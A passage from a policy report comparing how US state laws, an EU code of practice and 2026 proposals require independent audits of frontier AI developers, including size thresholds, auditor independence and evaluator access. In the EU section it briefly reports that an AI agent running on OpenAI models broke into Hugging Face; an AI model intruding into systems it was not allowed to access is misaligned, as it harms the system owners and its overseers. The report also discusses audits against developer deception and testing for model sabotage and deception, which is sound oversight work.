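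The Act's main penalties apply only to large developers, and private citizens cannot sue under it. A small developer that published a false claim about its model would be breaking the law, but the Act itself seems to offer no clear remedy. The forty-person company, which would not be audited, would thus also avoid a fine for misleading the people who have to rely on its word.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that an audit duty was premature without certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre considers this a weak argument, and the legislature allowed almost eighteen months between the signing and the first audit duty. That may be long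 enough to assemble audit teams, but the objection about standards is harder to answer. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet written generally accepted criteria for frontier AI.

### California and New York: the same line without the audit

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*. Both laws count a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) emphasises that, unlike Illinois's law, neither requires a yearly outside audit. Instead, they generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of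 AI regulation* (2026). In these two states, how much a developer must write about itself depends on whether its revenue exceeds $500 million.

In practice, the Illinois audit will reach many of the same companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate in all three states. A San Francisco company with billions in revenue can avoid the audit only by keeping its models out of Illinois. Once it publishes the audit report, Californians can read it too.

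Legislators in both states had tried to require audits earlier. California's SB 1047, passed in August 2024, would have required developers to retain an outside auditor every year from 2026. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, whatever the developer's revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This objection to using size to decide who is covered applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

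An earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030. It would have fined auditors up to $10,000 for negligence or knowingly misreporting, which is too little to deter a firm whose fees could be many times higher. The legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act included an audit requirement similar to the one in Illinois. The requirement was removed after months of negotiations that, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, industry heavily influenced. The early version also measured developers' size by spending, and would have covered those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

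Between the early bills and the final laws, legislators removed the outside reviewer and replaced a spending test with a revenue test. The second change gets less attention but matters more for start-ups. A company that raised $2 billion from investors, spent half of it on training and sold almost nothing would have needed an auditor under SB 1047. Today it falls below the revenue threshold in all three states, so restoring the audit in California or New York would not make it subject to one.

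CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Illinois is a partial exception because it went beyond what other states required, but it did so with the support of two of the companies that would be most affected.

### California regulates the reviewers

California, by contrast, set rules for reviewers in September 2026 without requiring anyone to hire them. Newsom signed SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a framework for IVOs under the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, IVOs must have appropriate expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the organisations they assess. Working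 groups will help identify safety standards, which could eventually give auditors in Illinois firmer criteria to apply.

The independence requirement is narrower than the federal bill's, which covers the whole industry. The announcement's wording would allow an IVO to advise one developer and verify another, so an IVO that hopes to win consulting work across the industry may not want a reputation for harsh verdicts.

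The framework is voluntary, so a developer of any size can decline to use an IVO. A small company that wants to convince a hospital or a bank that its model is safe can hire a reviewer that meets the same state requirements as one working for a much larger company. It would gain credibility without the state imposing a cost on firms that couldn't afford it.

But a developer with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer, and one that gets a bad assessment can choose not to return. The requirements for IVOs can limit conflicts of interest, but they can't create enough demand for an IVO to afford to lose a client. That demand will depend largely on whether customers, insurers or later laws start to require verification. A large developer could also hire a California IVO for its compulsory audit in Illinois, as long as the IVO met the Illinois rules.

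A second California bill, AB 1405, concerns a public register where AI auditors enrol with the state. Registration, which Anthropic's federal draft also includes for evaluators, is a lighter form of control than designation.

California's SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September, requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The state does not yet require independent audits for catastrophic risk.

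### Massachusetts: an outside judgement every 120 days

The Massachusetts proposal is part of a long economic development bill. The committee version, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* (2026), covers developers above the familiar thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual gross revenue, including affiliates. According to EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, that version only established a commission to consider, among other things, whether developers should have to hire outside auditors.

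A floor amendment then made outside review compulsory. The Massachusetts Senate's text, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), requires a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, and an independent evaluation of the dangers of the developer's models at least once every 120 days. No US state has yet enacted the second requirement.

The evaluation starts from a risk report that the developer writes itself. A large developer must publish one at least every 180 days, estimating how much of each type of catastrophic risk remains after its safeguards. The report must contain enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. The developer must engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing the report.

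In adequacy assurance, the evaluator itself assesses each type of risk, including whether the models could automate AI research in ways that make other dangers harder to control. It then reviews the developer's report, judges whether the disclosures are adequate, the method is rigorous and the redactions are appropriate, and states any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

The schedules for risk reports and evaluations don't quite match. Suppose a developer publishes risk reports on 1 January and 30 June, and its evaluators finish their work on 31 January and 30 July. These evaluations are 180 days apart, so the developer needs another one by 31 May, when the evaluator will be rereading a five-month-old report. The extra evaluation is useful if the models have changed since the last one, but otherwise much of it may be repetition.

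Evaluators would have better access than auditors in Illinois. They could use the developer's most capable models, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers to their questions. The developer could still restrict note-taking and copying, but only through "reasonable" security measures. The evaluator, not the developer, would publish the redacted report within 30 days of delivering the full version. The developer's managers could still request redactions on the permitted grounds, but they couldn't delay publication by withholding the report.

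The independence rules are also stricter, and they apply to both the audit and the evaluation. A reviewer may have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer or its affiliates. Before accepting the work, it must certify its independence in writing to the developer and the attorney general, disclosing who is funding the review and any other current or recent work for the developer.

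The developer still chooses the reviewer and may pay it at market rates unless the state has arranged another source of funding. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on financial dependence, because a specialist evaluator with ten employees could easily earn most of its income from one developer that needs three evaluations a year. The attorney general would have to set standards for evaluators, which could define how much dependence is too much.

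The amendment gives the attorney general several other ways to reduce that dependence. The office would explore licensing, arrange public or pooled funding if the legislature provides money, and support new organisations that want to become evaluators. It could also publish ratings of evaluators based on the rigour of their work and their record of finding real problems. Ratings would give evaluators a reason to be strict, but would work less well if they relied heavily on feedback from developers, which the amendment lists as a possible criterion.

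### The dispute and the conference committee

Anthropic has called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", as Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. OpenAI opposes it and wants states to adopt a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law. Google also disagrees with Anthropic about the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

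OpenAI's Donnie Fowler, who leads its state policy work, compares the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. In this comparison, the Massachusetts evaluation would be more like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The comparison fairly describes the difference in effort, but it also explains why someone might want the evaluation, since a car can pass that inspection and still have a dangerous engine.

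OpenAI also warns that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. The amendment's text only partly supports this. The evaluations run on a calendar schedule, and no clause makes a developer wait for one before releasing a model. Ryan adds that the state couldn't use the findings to halt AI development. The reviews could still cause delays indirectly, because the engineers who answer an evaluator's questions may also be preparing the next release. That burden would be heaviest for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, which would have fewer specialists to spare.

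The objection that state rules are inconsistent is stronger. Unless Congress overrides the state laws, a developer could face a compliance audit in Illinois, a slightly different one in Massachusetts and a federal audit as well. Illinois can partly address this by accepting compliance with a federal law instead of its own, provided that the federal law requires equivalent outside audits. The concern about inconsistency also helps explain OpenAI's position. The company supports independent assessment of the largest developers at the federal level, so its disagreement with Massachusetts is mostly about how often the reviews happen and who requires them.

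The proposal may not become law. The House passed its version of the economic development bill, which has no provisions on frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The Senate passed its version on 24 July, and on 30 July each chamber appointed three negotiators to a conference committee. One of them is Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. Governor Maura Healey's original proposal for the bill did not include these provisions.

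On 3 December the committee was still negotiating. Aaron Michlewitz, who leads the House negotiators, said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in conference, while the Senate's Michael Rodrigues was optimistic. The session ends on 5 January 2027, and the bill fails if the chambers haven't agreed by then. Under the amendment, both kinds of review start on 1 January 2027, so a last-minute deal would give developers no time to prepare for their new duties unless the negotiators move that date.

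### Coverage and independence

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE | California SB 813 | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None | $500 million a year |
| Outside review | Yearly compliance audit | None required | Voluntary | Yearly compliance audit, plus a risk evaluation at least every 120 days |
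| Main independence rule | No financial interest; fee cannot depend on the result | None | IVO independent of the organisations it assesses | No financial, operational or management dependence; written certificate |
| Does independence vary with the developer's size? | No | No | No | No |

None of these states requires a more independent reviewer as a developer grows. Illinois requires the same kind of auditor for a company with $501 million in revenue as for one with $50 billion, and none for a company with $499 million. Massachusetts would set a higher standard of independence, but it would be the same for every developer above the threshold. Only the federal bill has an intermediate tier, in which a developer needs an outside reviewer who meets a less demanding standard.

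There is a reasonable case for the simpler design, because a company with half a billion dollars in yearly revenue can probably pay for an independent reviewer, and the state has little reason to let it use a less independent one. The design is harder to defend for developers below that threshold, whom the states exempted instead of requiring a cheaper review. The states could have asked small developers for a narrower audit, or for one every three years, and kept the same rules on who may carry it out.

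A revenue threshold is also hard for outsiders to check, because private companies don't have to publish their accounts. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statements, but a company that wrongly places itself below the threshold won't appear on it. The Massachusetts committee text would have the attorney general review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, partly to develop a test that outsiders can verify. The attorney general could recommend lowering the thresholds, whereas the Under Secretary in the federal bill could only raise them.

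## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI: relief for small firms and for similar models

If the forty-person company offered its model in the European Union, its low revenue would not exempt it from outside review. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models depend on what a model can do. The code of practice that most leading developers have signed calls for an independent evaluator regardless of the developer's size. Small firms get relief mainly in how they organise internal checks. A developer of any size can avoid outside evaluation by showing that its new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one.

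### How a model enters and leaves the class

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out two ways a general-purpose model can fall into the "systemic risk" class. It may have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, regardless of revenue or spending. The Commission can update this compute threshold.

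The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers can usually predict this because they must reserve computing power in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. Under the Commission's guidelines, notification may therefore be due before training ends, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

*Article 52* allows a developer to argue, along with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to prove this, which is difficult if training is unfinished and there is no final model to test. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk. A developer can ask for a designation to be reassessed only after six months and with new evidence, according to the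 summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

### Where the code calls for an outsider

The code's rules for models in this class are in its Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025.

In the text that the Future of Life Institute hosts, a reviewer counts as "independent external" only if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and is free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions. The developer still chooses the reviewer and may pay it, and the code leaves open how large a fee creates dependence. The Massachusetts amendment uses almost the same words and leaves the same question open.

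Under the main rule, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to running their own. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and secure ways of handling information. Evaluators who need access to commercial secrets must also agree to protect them.

The developer has to give evaluators adequate access, time and computing power. Access can include the model's internal calculations, its step-by-step reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to adjust a model to pass a particular test.

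The code requires these outside evaluators to test the model itself, which the Illinois audit need not involve. The evaluators do not audit the safety framework, and the code requires no outside compliance audit like the one in Illinois. Instead, the developer assesses its own framework for both adequacy and compliance at least every 12 months.

The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, including those in the model report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and it may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. The developer can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

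The rule on security is weaker, since it calls for outside validation of a developer's defences only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A large company with a strong security department can review its own defences, while a small firm without specialists would have to hire an outside reviewer. This reverses the usual pattern, in which smaller firms may use less independent reviewers.

Many small developers could probably avoid the code's security duties altogether. The code exempts any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

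Someone inside the company must give the board "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" about how well the company manages systemic risk, so whether to use outside help is a matter of judgement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets this part of the code, finds that the measure containing this rule most needs clarification and offers a detailed checklist for it.

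### Models similar to one already assessed

A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer has to show this separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

The developer first chooses a reference model. This model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and had its model report received by the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well. The code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full risk assessment would require, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

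The developer then compares the two models, looking for any materially different way the new model could cause harm. It runs quick benchmarks of general and risk-relevant abilities, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error, or a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk. It must also know of no difference in behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and must leave a wide enough safety margin for what it doesn't know.

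Finally, the developer justifies the comparison in its model report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped, including the outside evaluation.

This exception makes sense, since a second outside evaluation of a nearly identical model would add little. But the developer makes the comparison itself, so the company that would have to pay for an evaluator also decides whether it needs one. The AI Office can challenge that decision later, but the code doesn't require the developer to get the Office's approval first.

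Small increases could also add up. The code doesn't expressly prevent a developer from using model A as the reference for model B, and then B as the reference for model C. If a developer disregarded an increase of two points on a benchmark five times in a row, the last model would score ten points above the first.

Readers may never learn that a developer has used the exception, because the code doesn't require a public summary of the model report for a similarly safe model.

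The exception also favours established developers, which can use their own earlier models as references. A newcomer would need another company's weights and private information. This is unfortunate, because a small developer that trails the leaders may well have built a model no more dangerous than those already on sale.

### When the search for an evaluator fails

The other exception applies when a developer fails to appoint a qualified independent evaluator despite searching early. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must also promptly notify the evaluators it identifies.

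If the search fails, the developer can still release the model, but it must run its own tests. It must also "take into account the potential additional uncertainty" when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in the model report how it met the conditions for the exception.

This prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. It also gives developers some reason to search half-heartedly, for example by offering a fee or a timetable that no good evaluator would accept. The code doesn't say whether a developer that finds an evaluator but can't afford one has failed to appoint one, which a small firm would want to know before relying on the exception.

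### What small firms get

The relief covers small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and the next size up, small mid-caps (SMCs). An SMC has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million, according to the Council of the EU. The limits for an SME are a third of these, at 250 employees, €50 million and €43 million. Because a firm has to meet only one of the two financial limits, a start-up with 200 employees, €10 million in sales and €1 billion from investors would still be an SME.

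The Act lets such firms comply in simpler ways, which may include exemptions from some reporting. The code puts this into practice as follows.

| Duty under the code | Most signatories | SMEs and SMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of the model | Required, with the two exceptions | Same, but may ask the AI Office for help |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required unless the model is similarly safe | Same, but may ask the AI Office for help |
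| Outside security review | Required if internal expertise is inadequate | Same |
| Board oversight of systemic risk | A committee or an independent body | One board member is enough |
| Executive who monitors systemic risk | Must not also run research or product development | At least one executive, with no stated ban on also running them |
| Assurance to the board | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help as appropriate | The supervisory board makes its own periodic assessment |
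| Model report | Full detail | Less detail, as far as size and capacity make this necessary |

The code thus relaxes independence for small firms only inside the company. Under its most significant concession, a small firm's head of research could also be the executive who monitors the risks of that research. A forty-person company may have no other executive who understands the model, but this arrangement makes the outside evaluator more important.

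The code says only that the AI Office "may provide support or resources" for outside evaluation. It does not promise money or a list of evaluators.

The 2026 amendments did not widen this relief. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added definitions of SMEs and SMCs to the Act and gave SMCs several benefits that smaller firms already had. These benefits mostly concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and include simpler technical documentation. The regulation left the rules on systemic-risk models unchanged, and the code had covered SMCs since 2025.

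EU negotiators provisionally agreed in June 2026 that certain other laws would use higher SMC limits of 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). The AI Act still uses the lower limits from 2025.

The amendments did little for small developers of these models, as the rules on fines show. The regulation caps many fines on SMCs at a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower. But this cap doesn't apply to the separate fines for developers of general-purpose models, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with €6 million in yearly turnover, 3% is €180,000, so the maximum fine is €15 million, two and a half times its turnover. The Commission could impose much less.

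### A small firm's first large model

Suppose a forty-person company called Tarn has €6 million in turnover and €300 million from investors. On 1 March 2027 it reserves enough computing power to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, the training takes 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU threshold but about an eighth of the US one, so Tarn would have no duties as a frontier developer under the US laws.

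Tarn has until 15 March to notify the Commission. It could argue that its model is unlikely to match the leading ones because they use far more compute. The Commission may not be persuaded, since Tarn has no test results yet.

If Tarn has signed the code and sends its notification on the last day, it must approve a safety framework by 12 April. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. One board member can oversee systemic risk, and the head of research can monitor it.

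Tarn can't use its only earlier model as a reference, because the new one is much more capable. A rival has published the weights of a similar model but not enough information about its training and safeguards for a full risk assessment. Tarn therefore needs an outside evaluator and runs a public call for one from 7 June to 2 July.

If a qualified evaluator applies, it could test the model from 2 to 27 August, and Tarn could release the model on 15 September. Tarn would normally have to send the AI Office the model report by that day, but it could ask for up to 15 more business days if it supplied an interim report.

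If nobody suitable applies, Tarn could still release the model on the same day, but it would need to be more cautious. Suppose it won't release any model that might score above 60 on a test of biological knowledge, and its own evaluation gives 55. With an outside evaluation, it might allow 3 points for error, giving an upper estimate of 58. Without one, it might allow 8 points, giving 63, and would have to add safeguards or delay the release. The code doesn't specify the extra margin, so Tarn would choose it.

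In 2028 Tarn releases an updated model with nearly the same capabilities and uses the 2027 model as its reference. Read literally, the code would allow this even if no outsider had evaluated the 2027 model, because that model still completed the full process under an exception. A small firm could then release two models in a row without any independent pre-release evaluation and still comply with the code.

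### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

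The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In one set, it asked developers about security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler also reports that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting had requested.

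The requests may show how many developers have used the exceptions, but outsiders cannot yet tell. The AI Office is still deciding which evaluators count as qualified and independent. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on both qualities. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The office has published its current views but says they may change.

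A strict score would make outside evaluations more credible than a lenient one would, but it would also disqualify more evaluators. More developers could then truthfully say that they had found nobody suitable, and more models would go without an evaluator. Small developers could suffer most from a shortage of evaluators, since an evaluator with more offers than it can accept may prefer larger clients.

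The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed when enforcement began, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A developer that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and has to report how it intends to comply, according to the Commission's filing instructions. But it has not committed to the code's definition of independence or to its conditions for skipping an outside evaluator.

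### Too many models, or too few checks?

Critics have said more about the threshold and enforcement than about the two exceptions, but some of their arguments also apply to the exceptions. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), written before the code was final, calls outside assessments indispensable because internal teams often cannot match their independence, variety of methods and credibility. On that view, a developer's own benchmarks are a poor basis for deciding that it doesn't need an outside assessment.

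The chapter's chairs worry that the rules will cover too many models. They want the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, and give developers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption. These changes would help Tarn more than the similarity exception does, because a model outside the class needs neither an outside evaluator nor a reference model. Excluding a model would also remove the developer's other systemic-risk duties, so a mistaken decision would put the public at greater risk.

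Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few developers of the most capable models. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, criticised Europe's "silence" after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It complained that the authorities had done too little about a large developer, not that they were asking too much of small ones.

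The AI Office's capacity matters to both sides because it must assess requests to leave the class and check the justifications of developers that use an exception. The chairs recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. The July 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" for the office but set no number.

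## Two proposals that do not scale independence by size alone

The American laws and bills set the outside review a developer needs largely by its revenue or spending. Two proposals from 2026 give these measures less weight. Brundage and colleagues recommend more thorough audits for developers of the most capable models, whatever the developers' size, and stricter independence rules for the auditors who do them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI's August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, would have government staff examine every developer above a fairly low spending threshold, with no easier tier for smaller ones.

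### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues work as follows.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor must assume | Protection against deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | The company's statements are broadly true | Almost none |
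| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Catches negligence and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internals, and any system, process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Catches most concealment |
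| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and surprise inspections | Nobody has a way of cheating that well-funded designers of the checks failed to foresee | Catches deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

If a developer reports that its model can't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, an AAL-1 auditor might spend three weeks running its own tests and trying to bypass the model's safeguards. The auditor could then report that it found no such ability, but it would have to take the company's word that customers use the model it tested. An AAL-2 auditor would check this, and would rerun some of the company's tests to see whether the company had published only the favourable results.

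The company might still have trained a more dangerous model in secret. At AAL-3, the auditors would look for one by comparing the company's total computing capacity with the work it has declared. If its chips could have performed 5 × 10^26 operations in a year and the declared work accounts for 4.2 × 10^26, up to 8 × 10^25 remain unexplained. That is almost enough to train what US law defines as a frontier model. At AAL-4, the auditors would also test whether someone had tampered with the records or the chips.

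Only AAL-1 was practical when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but concede that some other professions wouldn't call such a limited check an audit. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought that with quick investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. AAL-4 is meant for cases where even a hostile reader must be able to trust the result, such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

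The independence rules become stricter at each level. An AAL-1 auditor only has to make the usual conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, auditors need accreditation and income from a range of clients, and staff who move between an auditor and a developer must observe a cooling-off period. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4 adds several independently selected teams and probably a role for government.

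There is a case against giving the shallowest audit the weakest independence rules, because an AAL-1 auditor relies most on what the company tells it, so readers depend heavily on the auditor's willingness to ask awkward questions. A cooling-off period would not lengthen a three-week test. The better argument for lighter rules is that few people are qualified, and many of them own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work as subcontractors but not lead an audit.

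### Who would need which level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning models whose performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that have released a model within three months of the best in the past year. They use capability to draw these lines because it is more directly related to risk than computing power or spending, and because the newest capabilities are the least understood.

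Under this definition, whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on how fast the field is progressing. Suppose the best score on a set of tests was 60 a year ago and is 90 today. A model that scores 70 is then a frontier model. If last year's best had been 85, the same model would not be one, although it would be just as dangerous. The definition also misses a specialised model that does badly on general tests but knows a great deal about, say, viruses. The authors acknowledge both problems and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could catch specialised models.

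Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for AAL-2. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They propose no discount for small developers, but they raise the possibility that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt a developer whose actual risks don't justify an audit. This would help a small firm only if its model were harmless.

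### Lighter and fuller compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues describe a minimalist compliance review, in which an accounting firm reads governance documents, and two fuller versions. The middle version is annual and adds an evaluation firm such as METR, a review of internal procedures, and staff interviews. In the comprehensive version, specialists from several fields also examine the models and the systems around them, and the public gets a summary report.

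The two fuller versions turn the framework's promises into specific checks. For example, a developer might promise to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. The reviewer could then ask whether the developer has assigned two people to monitor the safety case and holds a meeting about it after each release. These questions have yes-or-no answers, which leaves a reviewer less room to be generous. The developer would also commit in advance to delaying certain steps, such as a release, until it complies in key areas.

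A company can mix these options according to its own priorities. Neither its size nor its models' capabilities determine the choice, though Homewood and colleagues suggest the minimalist version as one way to control costs. A big accounting firm leads the review in all three versions, so they differ much more in the reviewer's expertise and the depth of the work than in the reviewer's independence.

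That could suit a small developer, because its fee would matter little to a global accounting firm. But even independent accountants are unlikely to find much wrong if they see only organisation charts and board minutes. The firms might also turn down the work because the market is too small.

### Vague levels and few auditors

The assurance levels are too vague to serve as legal requirements. AAL-1 calls for "limited" attempts to break a model's safeguards and AAL-2 for "extensive" ones, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both call it AAL-2. Developers would then have a reason to hire whichever auditor charged least for the label.

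Brundage and colleagues call the levels "preliminary sketches" and want a new oversight body, modeled on the board that inspects the auditors of US listed companies, to define them more rigorously. The new body could give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether it reached the same conclusion. It could also withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. Until the body exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audits and auditors. The plan is sensible, but legislators would have to wait for the definitions before they could require AAL-2 by law.

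There may also be too few people to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR has about 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. If an AAL-2 audit takes eight people four months, an organisation with 24 auditors working on nothing else could complete nine a year.

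The authors accept that auditors couldn't meet the demand if every frontier developer wanted the highest level at once, but think broad coverage at the lower levels is achievable. They would train academic researchers as auditors, let specialists work under a lead auditor, and protect good-faith auditors from some lawsuits. Their case is strongest for AAL-1, which takes the least time and has the fewest restrictions on who may do the audit.

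### ARI's government examiners

ARI would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. A start-up that met the compute threshold and had spent $150 million on training would get the same examiners as the richest companies in the industry, even if it had no revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, that start-up would have no outside reviewer.

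Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- the automation of AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns
- autonomy, including loss of human control

The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks. It could change the technical requirements as safety research advanced, but it could not lower the required margin of safety.

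One government team would test the models, and another would examine each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams to supervise the largest banks. ARI argues both are necessary. Tests can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer has not responded, while examining the developer's practices can show that it never ran the tests it promised.

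Private verifiers (IVOs) would come in later, if at all. In the first phase, the government does all the examining, because ARI sees no healthy market of IVOs today. Each area of risk enters the second phase once an official certifies that it has enough accredited IVOs. The government and one IVO of the developer's choice then both examine the developer. In the third phase, the developer chooses one IVO and the government assigns another. Cyberattacks might reach the third phase while manipulation is still in the first.

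In the third phase, a developer would face ten IVO examinations per cycle, two in each of the five areas, although one IVO could do several. The government would still carry out some examinations in every area, partly so that it could judge the IVOs' work. If the developer's chosen IVO found full compliance and the assigned one found serious breaches, the difference would trigger a review. An IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The assigned IVO would give the chosen one a reason to be honest, and experimental evidence from another industry suggests that assigned auditors are themselves more truthful.

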